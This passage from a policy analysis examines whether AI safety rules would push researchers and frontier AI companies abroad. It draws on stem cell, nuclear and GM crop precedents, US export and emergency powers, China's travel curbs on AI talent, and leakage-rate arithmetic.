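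In the country with the rule, departures rose 3 points more among large-model researchers than among the others, compared with 1 point more in the country without it. The estimated effect of the rule is therefore 2 points, although departures among the affected researchers rose by 5.

Few people train frontier models, which makes it hard to detect whether a safety rule drives them away. If a country lost 20 of its 1,000 large-model researchers a year to the rule, the effect would be 2 percentage points. With 1,000 researchers in each group, a study's margin of error would be about 4 points, so its results could be inconclusive. Following researchers for several years would help, as would adding other countries if they adopted similar rules.

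The study should also count new arrivals, since visa policy seems to have had its largest effect on them. It should track where existing companies add jobs and how many residents start working remotely for foreign employers. It should begin before legislators introduce the bill, because some people will leave in anticipation, and it should record participants' views on AI risk at the start to test Belrose's prediction that the less cautious ones leave first.

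An experiment with hypothetical job offers would be quicker. Researchers would choose between pairs of offers in which the pay, computing power, country and AI rules varied at random. If people needed an extra $60,000 a year to accept a job under a licensing law but only $1,000 under a disclosure law, those amounts would show how much each law matters compared with other reasons for moving. Researchers have overstated their plans to move before, so whoever runs the experiment should follow the participants for a few years to see who moves.

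## What happened when other fields of research were restricted

In 2001 the US government restricted funding for research on human embryonic stem cells but not for neighbouring fields of biology. Economists can therefore use those fields to estimate roughly what would have happened without the restriction. The case is only an analogy for AI, and nearly all the scientists were academics, but no AI rule has produced comparable records. Nuclear power and genetically modified crops faced heavier rules, but there is much less data on individual researchers in those industries.

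### What the 2001 policy restricted

Embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, so doctors hope to grow replacement tissue from them. James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin first isolated them from human embryos in 1998. Obtaining them usually destroys an embryo five or six days old, which opponents liken to abortion. Once isolated, the cells keep dividing, so laboratories can share the resulting "cell line" for years.

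On August 9, 2001, President George W. Bush announced that federal money could pay for research on human embryonic stem cell lines that already existed, but not for creating or studying new ones. Scientists could still do both with private, state or local money.

Scientists saw Bush's policy as a restriction, even though it provided the first federal money for research on these cells. The Clinton administration had gone further in August 2000, when it promised to fund work on new lines as long as somebody else paid to create them, and invited applications. Bush said more than 60 lines would qualify, but five years later only 21 did, according to *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research* (Levine 2006). All 21 had been grown on mouse cells, which made them harder to use in patients.

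Laboratories with federal grants also had to keep unapproved cells away from equipment and buildings the grants had paid for. Arnold Kriegstein, who directed a stem cell institute in San Francisco, said in Capitol Weekly's *Study sees stem-cell gold rush* that his institute could have shared equipment by accounting for every expense, but decided this "would be a nightmare". It needed new facilities instead.

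State policies differed. In November 2004 Californians approved Proposition 71, which promised $3 billion for stem cell research over ten years. Louisiana, Michigan and South Dakota banned research on embryos. An American scientist could therefore escape most of these restrictions without leaving the country.

### Job offers, plans and preferences

Aaron Levine, then a doctoral student at Princeton, surveyed 1,033 American stem cell scientists in autumn 2005 and 3,751 other biomedical scientists the following January. About a third of the first group and a quarter of the second gave usable answers.

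He first reported on job offers. California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006), a blog post that quotes his article at length, gives the main results for heads of laboratories. Those who worked on stem cells were 1.6 times as likely as other laboratory heads to have received a job offer in the past year, and 5.3 times as likely to have received one from abroad. Among scientists at all levels, 34 percent of offers to stem cell scientists came from California, compared with 11 percent of offers to other scientists.

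The foreign offers were less alarming than they sound. About 12 percent of the stem cell laboratory heads surveyed, or roughly 25 people, had offers from both home and abroad. Levine wrote that there were too few international offers to support firm conclusions, according to BioEdge's *ARE STEM CELL SCIENTISTS MIGRATING?* New and fashionable fields also tend to attract more offers, whatever the government does. California's lead is harder to explain that way, but its universities had been recruiting stem cell scientists since the 1990s, and at the time of the survey, lawsuits had kept Proposition 71 from funding any research.

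Levine also asked laboratory heads whether they expected to leave their institution within three or four years. Thirty-four percent of those in stem cell research thought they probably would, compared with 21 percent in other fields. Much of this difference came from states with restrictive laws. After he adjusted for age, tenure and other characteristics, stem cell scientists in those states rated their chance of leaving about 1.1 points higher on a ten-point scale. Permissive laws had no clear effect on whether people planned to stay.

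Levine's results on preferred destinations were nearly the reverse. He asked scientists who used human embryonic cells or expected to, and other scientists, which three states they would most like to work in. The five states with permissive policies made up 66 percent of the first group's choices and 32 percent of the second group's (Levine 2007, *State Stem Cell Policies and the Geographic Preferences*). Permissive laws had a large effect, but he detected no effect from restrictive laws. That may be because he left out states that almost nobody chose, and a ban can't make a state much less popular if few scientists wanted to live there anyway.

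The answers suggest that restrictions made scientists willing to leave, and that money and legal security influenced where they hoped to go. But policy was seldom their main concern. When asked to choose the most important of eight factors in a move, 37 percent of laboratory heads named the strength of the network of collaborators, and only 15 percent named state funding. Junior scientists most often chose the prospect of tenure. The laboratory heads' answers fit the case for network effects, since California and Massachusetts already had strong groups of collaborators.

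A state without such a group could still become more attractive by spending heavily. Levine told scientists elsewhere about a New Jersey plan to spend $150 million on buildings and $230 million on research, and asked how interested they would be in working there. Their average rating was 3.0 out of 10 if the plan failed and 6.9 if it passed. However, their answers did not commit them to moving, and New Jersey's legislature had already rejected similar plans.

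Levine's later article *Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists* (2010) reports that permissive policies also predicted which countries scientists preferred. China appealed mainly to members of the Chinese diaspora, whatever their field, while Singapore appealed to stem cell scientists in particular. A small country with a welcoming policy could therefore interest specialists who had no family connection to it. Levine's *State stem cell policy and the geographic preferences of scientists* (2012) finds the same pattern among American states, at least for the field's early years.

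### Where the scientists went

Some well-known stem cell scientists left. Roger Pedersen moved from the University of California, San Francisco, to Britain in 2001, citing political uncertainty. He decided to go before Bush announced his policy on stem cell research, so uncertainty alone was enough to drive him away. The University of Michigan's stem cell centre lost several researchers after the state passed restrictive laws.

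The addresses on scientists' papers provide more complete evidence. Researchers can use MEDLINE, a large database of medical research, to track where individual American scientists moved between 1998 and 2008, and to compare those who published on human embryonic cells with other life scientists.

Emigration barely changed. Among scientists who moved to another city, those working on human embryonic cells became somewhat more likely to go abroad in 2003, but the increase was too small to distinguish from chance and soon reversed. The evidence that California attracted scientists is clearer. Of the embryonic stem cell scientists who changed cities, about 5 percent moved to California in 2003 and 12 percent in 2006, after Proposition 71 passed. The share then fell back to around 7 percent, which was normal for life scientists. Embryonic stem cell scientists already in California also became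 less likely to leave.

The stem cell policies had a small effect on where scientists moved, and most of that movement was within the United States. Scientists moved much less than their job offers and stated plans suggested, partly because a disproportionate share already worked in supportive states and had less reason to move. The full loss might be greater, because the records omit people who stopped publishing and foreign scientists who decided not to come.

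### What happened to American research

A country can lose research even if its scientists stay, because they may do less of it or change subject. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) tried to measure that loss in *Growing Stem Cells*. They counted how many later papers by American authors, and how many by others, cited 16 founding papers on human embryonic stem cells. They did the same for 51 founding papers on RNA interference, a method of silencing genes. American scientists had pioneered both fields in the late 1990s, but the government restricted only stem cell research.

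If American work on the two subjects had kept pace, the policy would have had no visible effect. In fact, American follow-on research on embryonic cells fell well short of what the comparison predicted:

| Period | American shortfall |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 51% |
| 2002–2003 | 59% |
| 2004–2007 | 29% |

By 2007 the gap was too small to distinguish from zero. But the size of the gap depends partly on the comparison. When Furman and colleagues used research on animal and adult stem cells as the comparison instead, American work was significantly behind only in 2002 and 2003. They trusted that comparison less because many laboratories combined the different kinds of cell, and the policy might have affected research on all of them.

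The August announcement came too late to explain the decline in 2001, since a paper usually takes at least six months to appear. Furman and colleagues think uncertainty after the 2000 election had already discouraged scientists. If so, the possibility of a future rule reduced the time scientists spent on research, just as it led Pedersen to leave his university.

The recovery owed a lot to money from other sources. Scientists at the 25 leading American universities recovered almost completely, while those at other institutions did not. Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had received about $50 million from donors by 2006, a sum few universities could have matched. American scientists also worked with foreign colleagues who had fewer restrictions, and the number of their joint papers showed no lasting decline. State funding helped later, but little of it had arrived when the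 recovery began.

*Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) used author locations for 79,939 stem cell articles, including 1,847 on human embryonic cells, and found that the policy had no significant overall effect on the American share. This conflicts with Furman and colleagues' result less than it seems to, since both teams found an early lag followed by a recovery. Only 42 papers on human embryonic cells appeared worldwide in the field's first five years, so even a severe early shortfall would barely affect a total that runs to 2010. Furman and colleagues had far more material from the early years because they counted every paper that cited the founding work.

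Vakili and colleagues also compared countries, and this result may be more useful for AI. They classed 34 countries as "flexible" and ten, including Germany, France, Italy and Japan, as "constrained", meaning that law or culture severely limited work on human embryonic cells.

| Share of the world's papers, to 2010 | Human embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
|---|---|---|---|
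| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Flexible countries | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Constrained countries | 11% | 28% | 25% |

The constrained countries had less than half the share that their strength in related fields would suggest. Many German and Japanese scientists probably worked on something else, so these figures don't show that they emigrated. The figures also can't show how much these countries would have published without restrictions, since the field was new and their scientists may have shared the public's doubts. Still, a country that largely forbade the work ended up doing much less of it, while one that only withheld some funding recovered within a few years.

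Other governments saw an opportunity in American reluctance over research on human embryonic cells. Researchers in China, India and Brazil told one interviewer that this reluctance gave them a real chance in the field. Within the United States, publications grew quickly in the states that funded the research early and declined in those that never did. By 2010, California produced 30 percent of American papers in the field.

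### Nuclear power: building moved and much research stalled

American nuclear regulation grew much stricter in the 1970s, and utilities often had to redesign plants while building them. Electricity demand also grew more slowly than expected, and high interest rates made every delay more expensive. As a result, utilities cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973 and then ordered no more for about thirty years.

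Reactor building continued abroad, often with American designs. France built most of its reactors to a design first licensed from the American company Westinghouse. South Korea learned from another American company, Combustion Engineering, and later exported its own reactors. China started up an AP1000, a newer Westinghouse model, in 2018, five years before the United States started its first. These countries acquired designs and training under contract, so they didn't need large numbers of American engineers to emigrate.

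Research on more experimental reactors largely stalled. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ran a reactor fuelled with molten salt from 1965 to 1969, but federal budget choices later ended the programme. Nobody built a successor for about half a century, until Chinese scientists used Oak Ridge's published work to develop a small one in Gansu. Because budget choices ended the American programme, this isn't a clean example of what regulation does, but it does show that abandoned research can resume decades later in another country without any of the original researchers.

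This partly supports Heninger's claim that clusters seldom reappear elsewhere after they are destroyed. Invention slowed, as he would expect, but other countries built large industries from what the Americans had already invented.

TerraPower, a reactor company founded by Bill Gates, planned to build its first reactor in China, where it expected to get one running sooner. It gave up that plan after the American government tightened its nuclear export rules in 2018, and then chose a site in Wyoming. A government that regulates a technology heavily at home may also stop companies from taking it abroad.

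### Genetically modified crops: BASF moved part of its research

The clearest case of a company moving is BASF, the German chemical company. The European Union requires approval before anyone can grow a genetically modified crop, and from the late 1990s national governments blocked or delayed most applications. BASF waited more than a decade for permission to grow Amflora, a potato that produces starch for industry. It received approval in 2010, but few farmers planted the potato.

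BASF then moved its plant science headquarters from Limburgerhof, Germany, to its site near Raleigh, North Carolina, after announcing the transfer in January 2012. It also stopped developing crops meant only for Europe, closed smaller sites in Germany and Sweden, and planned to cut or relocate about 140 European jobs.

But BASF kept plant research in Ghent and Berlin, where scientists could still look for useful genes. It moved the managers and the work closest to the market to North America, where farmers were already buying modified seed and BASF was developing crops with the American company Monsanto. Companies can therefore keep the research that a country's rules allow and move work on the products those rules obstruct to a better location.

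BASF blamed the headquarters' move out of Germany on a lack of acceptance among European consumers, farmers and politicians. Being closer to customers mattered at least as much in the move as getting away from regulators. A lighter approval process might not have kept the headquarters in Germany if farmers still refused the seed, and even after moving, BASF needed European approval to sell modified crops in Europe.

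Unlike the stem cell policy, this case gives no way to estimate how many scientists would have left anyway. It mainly shows that a large company will move research managers overseas when its home market is hostile and it already has a profitable market and an office abroad.

### How far AI resembles these fields

| Case | Strictness | Equipment | Money at stake | Willing hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
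| Stem cells, United States | Conditions on federal funding | Small laboratories, easily copied | Mostly grants and donations | Other states, Britain, Israel, Singapore |
| Nuclear power, United States | Licences to build and run each plant | Fixed plants, portable designs | Billions per plant, repaid over decades | France, South Korea, China |
| Modified crops, EU | Approval for each crop | Portable seeds, field trials tied to land | Large seed market in the Americas | United States |
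| AI under a disclosure law | Reports and audits | Portable code, fixed data centres | $211 billion raised in 2025 | Britain, China and others |
| AI under a national pause | Ban on the largest training runs | The same | The same | Fewer, if allies join or chips are withheld |

Disclosure laws such as SB 53 are milder than any of the historical rules. If cutting scientists off from their largest funder caused so little emigration, reporting requirements seem unlikely to cause much.

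A pause would close the routes by which American stem cell research recovered. The federal government had restricted only its own spending, so private research remained legal. Harvard could replace federal money with donations, and California could offer scientists a refuge. Under a pause, no donor or state could fund a training run that federal law forbade. The constrained countries are a closer comparison, and they ended up with a much smaller share of the field. The evidence doesn't show how many of their scientists left and how many changed subject, which matters a great deal for the leakage rate.

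The effect of a state law should look more like the stem cell case. When rules differed within the United States, most scientists who moved stayed in the country. If California adopted a strict AI law by itself, some researchers might go to Texas or Washington State, which would hurt California but do little harm to the nation. However, fewer AI researchers might move, because they would have to leave an established cluster, whereas stem cell scientists were moving towards one.

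The financial incentives to relocate are much stronger in AI than they were in stem cell research. Fewer than 3 percent of the embryonic stem cell scientists in the MEDLINE records worked for companies, and their field was years away from a product. Frontier AI companies can pay to relocate whole teams, as BASF did, and have more to gain from moving if a rule blocks their main business. But BASF's best customers were already abroad, while most American AI companies would be moving away from theirs.

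AI is closer to nuclear power than to stem cell research in the equipment it needs. A stem cell laboratory can start again in another country with a few freezers and some trained staff, but a data centre for frontier training costs billions and needs a large power supply. Unlike reactor operators, however, AI researchers can work far from their equipment, so a rule may move the data centres without moving the researchers.

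Finally, the lost time that worried Krishnan could matter much more in AI than it did in biology. American stem cell research fell behind for several years but had roughly caught up by 2007, long before the cells became a routine treatment. OpenAI's current models far surpass GPT-4, which was its best model in December 2023. An AI company that lost three years might never catch up, and its executives would consider that when deciding whether to wait out a pause or try to leave.

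## Whether a frontier AI company could leave its country

A company that wanted to escape a pause by moving abroad would need its own government to let it leave. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, a 2026 essay from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argues that the American president could block such a move with existing powers, and probably would. If so, a strict federal rule might still drive away individual researchers, but probably not a whole company such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

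No frontier AI company has tried to leave the United States, so any answer about whether one could is a forecast. The closest cases are Anthropic's disputes with the Trump administration and China's treatment of the startup Manus. Neither began with an AI safety law, so both are analogies.

### What a company would have to take with it

Redwood Research imagines a company that wants to get beyond the American government's reach. The company would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property, above all its model weights. Weights are the numbers set during a model's training, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. If the company moved to London but rented chips in the United States instead of moving its own, the American government could still cut off its access to them.

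The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations govern sending sensitive goods and technology abroad, including advanced AI chips. Taking a chip out of the country counts as an export even if nobody sells it. The government has used these rules to restrict what companies could send to Huawei, the Chinese electronics maker.

To restrict a departing company's money, the president could use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets him freeze assets and block transactions that involve a foreign interest. The company would almost certainly need to make such transactions, if only to rent an office or open a bank account abroad. The president can use either power without a vote in Congress, and people who defy them can go to prison.

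A company could hardly leave in secret. Hundreds or thousands of employees would have to know. Redwood Research points out that a frontier company would also need to move millions of chips, while smugglers usually move a few thousand at a time. Any bank, cloud provider or shipping firm that helped would be breaking the law too.

The company could instead abandon its American assets and start again abroad. But Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which supply most of the computing power, have almost all their AI data centres in the United States. Chipmakers rely on American equipment and software, so the US government could press them not to sell the company replacement chips. International banks would refuse the company's business to protect their own access to the American market. Redwood Research doubts that the company could compete with those that stayed by relying on what its employees remember.

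The size of this last obstacle is uncertain, because Redwood Research found no good estimates of where each company's chips are. A company that already had half its chips abroad would lose much less by leaving.

### Whether the law allows it

The case for blocking chips is the strongest. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which underlies the Commerce Department's rules, defines an export as sending or taking an item out of the country, so it covers a company that ships its own hardware to itself abroad. The Act also exempts most of the department's decisions from the usual court review of government agencies. If a move to a friendly country such as Britain didn't yet need a licence, the department could require one at once by sending the company an "is informed" letter, which Lawfare says needs no public consultation.

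IEEPA is broad, but the president can use it only after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes wholly or largely from outside the United States. That could be an obstacle, because a company's wish to leave begins inside the country. The president could argue that the threat is a foreign power gaining control of the company's systems. This would be easier to argue about China than about Britain, although courts rarely second-guess a president's emergency declarations. Redwood Research concludes that the recent court ruling against President Trump's tariffs doesn't help a departing company, because tariffs are taxes and blocking the move would be a ban. The text of the act supports that reading, since it gives the president power to prohibit transactions and never mentions tariffs.

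The act also contains two exceptions that Redwood Research doesn't discuss. The president can't use it to stop ordinary travel, so engineers could still go abroad. The president also can't use it to stop the export of "informational materials" such as books and films. Two federal courts relied on that exception in 2020 when they halted Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok, and a company might claim that it covers model weights too. The exception doesn't cover some items already under export control, which gives the government a reason to control weights before anyone tries to move them.

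Redwood Research asserts that moving a company's intellectual property abroad would be illegal, but one reader objected that no export rule seemed to cover model weights. The Biden administration had written a rule covering the weights of the most capable unpublished models, but the Trump administration scrapped it in May 2025, just before companies had to comply.

The June 2026 directive on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 weakened the objection. It was the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. It also showed how quickly the government can act. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and switched both models off for every customer, because the order covered foreigners inside the country, including Anthropic's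 own foreign employees (Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5*).

Lawyers doubted that the order was sound. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of export law unprecedented. Just Security, a legal journal, noted that the Commerce Department normally sends letters like this one about activities that might help someone build weapons of mass destruction, and has often used them for chip sales to China. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog found that the letter to Anthropic cited a regulation on military intelligence users in a few countries, including Russia and China, yet restricted foreigners of every nationality. The letter also cited a provision allowing temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security, which fits the case better.

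Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, argued that using a model through a website or app isn't an export at all, according to Gizmodo. But that argument would do little for a company that wanted to leave, because the company would have to send its model's weights abroad, which doesn't happen when someone in Paris uses a chatbot. The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Anthropic might have relied on an exemption for software that is already widely available, but that exemption wouldn't cover weights a company has kept secret.

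The government soon dropped the controls, and access began to return on July 1 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). The government therefore probably has the power to stop weights from leaving the country, though this is not settled. Its power over chips is much clearer.

### Whether the government would use these powers

The forecast also depends on political will. Redwood Research compares a frontier company leaving to Lockheed Martin, the arms manufacturer, announcing a move to Canada. It expects an outcry that would push any president to act, and notes that the White House called American dominance in AI a "national security imperative" in its 2025 AI Action Plan. It thinks the government would also stop moves to allied countries, since the US has used the threat of sanctions to make European companies comply with its Iran policy.

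Readers replied that the same government lets Nvidia sell advanced chips to China and supports new data centres in the Middle East, which seems inconsistent with being determined to keep AI at home. Redwood Research answers that chip sales bring profits, jobs and tax revenue to the United States and a president can stop them later, whereas a company that had left would bring in much less and would be hard to force back. These differences are real, but the chip sales still show that commercial interests can prevail over security officials, and a frontier company has many commercial allies.

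Another objection is that a company could move its headquarters to Europe and go on renting American data centres. Redwood Research would say that this leaves the government in control, which is true if the government wants to use that control. But a company may only want to escape one rule, and whether the move achieves that depends on how legislators wrote the rule. A company that moved to London would still need a licence if the law required one for large training runs on American soil, but it might escape a rule for companies with American headquarters.

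The company's position would also improve over time. AI chips go out of date within a few years, so computing capacity in the long run depends on where companies install new ones, and factories in Asia make most of them. Washington could still pressure those factories because they use American equipment, as Redwood Research expects, but it would have to keep up the pressure for years against a company based in a friendly country. European governments are also trying to depend less on American technology, which would gradually make such pressure less effective.

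The forecast is convincing for a company that moves suddenly while on bad terms with the president, but less convincing for one that moves abroad gradually over a decade while staying on good terms with the US government.

### What the government could not easily stop

Redwood Research accepts that individuals could probably leave with their own money. Since 1958, the Supreme Court has treated foreign travel as part of the liberty the Constitution protects, and many frontier researchers are foreign citizens who can go home.

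The American government has some power over what Americans do abroad. In October 2022 the Commerce Department barred American citizens and residents from helping to make advanced chips in China without a licence, and many stopped working for Chinese chip companies. It could write a similar rule for frontier AI, but that rule would have little effect on foreign researchers who had gone home for good. It would also be awkward to apply to Britain or France, where Americans already work at AI laboratories with the American government's approval.

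Researchers who leave can also found new companies. Former researchers from Meta and Google DeepMind started the French company Mistral in 2023. It recruits from American laboratories and buys American chips, and the US government has not objected. Redwood Research argues that a few people moving to Mistral is politically different from a mass departure, and that a new company starts without the old company's model weights, money and hardware. Lacking these may keep it behind for years, but Yang Zhilin took none of Google's or Meta's weights to Beijing, and American startups now build on his company's models.

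A company can also hire its next thousand researchers abroad. Redwood Research expects even gradual moves to provoke a backlash, but OpenAI has been publicly building up its London hub. So far this looks like ordinary expansion, and a government would find it hard to say when it became a departure. If a restrictive rule took effect, a company with 1,000 researchers in London could quickly shift projects to them, provided it had computing power the rule didn't cover and could lawfully share the model weights.

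### Rules that follow the company

A company gains less by leaving a country if the country's rules still apply to it afterwards. Article 2 of the EU's AI Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. A maker outside the EU must generally appoint a representative there, and the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its yearly worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue, the fine could reach $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times the largest fine for a single violation of SB 53.

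A French company that moved to California to escape the Act would therefore also have to give up its European customers. Some companies instead withhold products, which doesn't require moving anyone. In 2024 Meta kept new models that could interpret images out of the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation.

Not every safety rule has this reach. How far a company must go to escape depends on what the rule attaches to:

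| The rule applies to | To escape it, a company must |
|---|---|
| Models offered to residents | Give up those customers |
| Training in domestic data centres | Train abroad, though its staff can stay |
| Companies with headquarters in the country | Move its legal seat |
| Citizens and residents, wherever they work | Replace them with foreign staff |

A pause would probably fall into the second row, so it would be easier to escape than the AI Act, even though it is much stricter. Legislators could make it harder to escape by also banning domestic sales of any model whose training would have broken the pause. Relocating would then make sense only for a company that could do without the home market. The ban would be a serious deterrent in the United States but a weak one in a small country, where a company would lose little by leaving.

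### What companies threatened and what they did

OpenAI made the best-known threat of this kind in May 2023. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in London that the company would try to comply with the draft AI Act but would stop operating in the EU if it couldn't. Two days later he wrote that it had no plans to leave. OpenAI has since put its European headquarters in Dublin and signed the EU's code of practice. Altman had threatened to withdraw a product, and doing so would have moved few researchers.

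In August 2024 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Scott Wiener, the state senator who had introduced the bill, answered that moving would achieve nothing, because it covered companies doing business in California wherever they had their headquarters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the next month, so neither claim was tested.

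SB 53 then became law, and no frontier company has left California over it. Anthropic has since signed its long San Francisco lease. But SB 53 dropped SB 1047's harshest requirement, so the fact that companies stayed doesn't prove Kwon wrong about the earlier bill.

Unfulfilled threats to leave are hard to interpret, because a company may stay either because it was bluffing or because its threat persuaded a governor to veto the bill. Frontier companies have stayed under the rules that passed, but that doesn't show what they would have done under the ones that failed.

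Redwood Research concludes that companies will no longer be able to bargain by threatening to relocate. That may be true when they bargain with the federal government, but threats to leave a state are still credible. California has no export controls and can't stop a company from moving to Texas. In 2024, Elon Musk announced that SpaceX would make that move in protest at a California law on gender identity in schools.

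The hardest test of whether an AI company would leave its country came in 2026, in a dispute over military use rather than safety regulation. Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The US government cancelled the company's Pentagon contract, ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology and labelled it a "supply chain risk", making it the first company to receive that label, according to City AM's *Sadiq Khan invites Anthropic to move to London*. Khan, London's mayor, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive offering a "stable, proportionate and pro-innovation environment". The British government proposed a bigger London office and a dual stock listing, according to *London Is Coming for Anthropic*, an opinion post on HackerNoon.

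A second offer followed the June directive. Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, asked the European Commission to explore bringing Anthropic to the EU, promising legal certainty, market access and capital. He admitted that people would doubt it could be done (Stanciuc, 2026, *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe*).

Anthropic stayed and went to court. A judge in California temporarily blocked the designation, but the government said it still applied under another law. In October the company was asking a full appeals court to reconsider a 2–1 ruling in that second case (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). If a blacklisting and two invitations from abroad didn't make Anthropic leave, a reporting duty almost certainly wouldn't. There is no sign that the company tried to leave, so the case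 doesn't show that it couldn't. It does suggest that an American company in dispute with its government would rather sue than emigrate. But a lawsuit might not help a company under a pause if Congress had clearly authorised the pause.

### How China stops companies and people from leaving

The AI startup Manus did leave China, at least at first. It makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports, so it isn't a frontier company in the sense used here. The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* reports that Manus's Chinese founders launched it in March 2025, then moved the headquarters and core team to Singapore after raising money from the American investor Benchmark. In December Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion. Chinese observers at first saw this as a template for startups with global ambitions. Neither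 the move nor the planned sale was an escape from safety rules.

Beijing opened an investigation in January 2026 and in March barred two of Manus's founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving China. On April 27 the state planning agency ordered the parties to cancel the company's sale to Meta (Liu, 2026, *China blocks Meta’s acquisition of Chinese-founded AI startup Manus*). By then the staff were in Meta's Singapore offices and investors such as Tencent had received their money, according to Chan in *China blocks Meta's $2 billion Manus AI deal over tech transfer concerns*. Someone briefed on the order told the Financial Times that it was mainly a warning, because a finished deal is hard to undo.

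Meta undid the deal anyway. By June it had cut its operational and data ties with Manus (Lee, 2026, *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*), and in August Manus was returning to independence (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal*). Beijing could still reach the company despite its foreign address, foreign owners and completed sale, probably in part because two of its founders were still in China. This supports Redwood Research's view that a determined government can reach a company that has left. But Manus remained a Singapore company, so Beijing got the sale to an American owner reversed without bringing the business back to China.

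China has also tightened its control over individuals:

- In May 2026 reports emerged that founders, researchers and executives at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval to travel abroad. Officials choose them for their importance to the country rather than their seniority, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*.
- In July new investment rules restricted sending technical staff to work abroad in connection with prohibited exports (Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*).
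- On September 15 exit bans became possible for citizens who break technology export rules. People who commit offences abroad can lose the right to leave for six months to three years after they return (AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026)).
- Later that month the travel limits reached the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips (Bloomberg's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*).

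The reports on travel approval rely on anonymous officials or insiders, and nobody outside the government knows how many people are on the list. Even so, China can stop researchers from leaving, which American law makes very difficult. The US government's powers mainly cover chips, money and perhaps model weights, so an American researcher who gave up all three could still leave.

### What exit controls do to people deciding whether to come

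Stopping AI researchers from leaving a country makes others less willing to move there, because they will wonder whether they could leave again. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said in Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* that China had done a "very good job" of bringing talent home but that these moves now looked like "one way journeys".

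A hypothetical example shows how restrictions on leaving a country could deter researchers from moving there. Suppose a researcher has a safe job worth 100 to her and an offer from another country. She thinks the new job has a 75 percent chance of being worth 120 and a 25 percent chance of being worth 20. If she can leave a bad job for something worth 80, the offer is worth 0.75 × 120 + 0.25 × 80 = 110, and she accepts. If she can't leave, it is worth 0.75 × 120 + 0.25 × 20 = 95, and she declines, even though she would probably never have wanted to leave.

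The loss is largest among people who are unsure how the move will turn out, usually foreigners and those who have been away for a long time. Visa policy also seems to have affected these people most. China may accept this loss because it recruits few foreigners and trains many researchers itself. A country that depends on immigrants, like the United States, would lose much more. Its limits on companies should do less harm than limits on people, since researchers who join an American laboratory know they can leave it even if the laboratory can't leave the country. The June directive was different because it showed foreign staff that they could lose access to their own employer's best models in an afternoon.

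Exit controls may also push people to leave before they become important enough to be restricted. The Straits Times' report suggests that engineers with global ambitions may have to choose between staying in China and leaving earlier in their careers, and Liu cites analysts who expected founders to start their companies abroad from the outset. The travel limits are too new for migration data to show whether this is happening. If it is, China will lose graduates and future founders in exchange for keeping its current stars. It may not notice the loss for years, because people who leave at 22 aren't on any list of strategic talent.

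## How migration would change the pace of capability and safety research

Emigration changes the overall pace of AI research only if researchers do more research after they move, do less, or quit. No AI safety rule has displaced enough people to measure this effect, so estimates have to rely on simple models and on data about how AI companies do research today, regardless of the rules they face.

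### The leakage rate

The leakage rate is the share of research lost at home that reappears abroad. It equals the share of displaced researchers who resume the work in another country, multiplied by the ratio of their productivity there to their productivity at home.

Suppose one country has all of the world's 1,000 frontier researchers, and a new rule makes 100 of them give up frontier work there. Forty resume it abroad, where each gets 60 percent as much done as before. The leakage rate is 0.4 × 0.6, or 24 percent, so the world's research effort falls by the equivalent of 76 researchers, or 7.6 percent. That is about three-quarters of what the rule could have achieved if the goal was less frontier research in the world, though someone who wanted to keep talent at home would call it a failure.

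The other 60 people might move into safety research, take jobs elsewhere in the software industry or retire. Their number matters as much as the emigrants' productivity, but even the stem cell records don't show it.

Emigrants may keep more than 60 percent of their output if they lose only the benefits of a cluster. Moretti's patent data implied that moving to a much smaller cluster reduces output by only about 9 percent, which would make the leakage rate 36 percent. A much larger loss would have to come from something else, such as a shortage of chips.

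Leakage can also exceed 100 percent, but by this definition only if emigrants get more done abroad than they did at home. If 80 of the 100 resumed the work and each got 30 percent more done, leakage would be 104 percent and the rule would have sped up the research it was meant to slow. This could happen if foreign employers gave them more computing power or spared them a lot of compliance work.

The definition of the leakage rate leaves out how migration affects people other than the migrants. Emigrants may teach their new colleagues, and a government that sees a chance to catch up may hire more local researchers, as Belrose predicted. Both would add to research abroad. Researchers who stay may get less done as their cluster shrinks, as inventors in Rochester did after Kodak's decline. A rule could therefore speed up world research even if the measured leakage rate is below 100 percent, or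 slow it by more than the rate implies.

### Researchers and computing power

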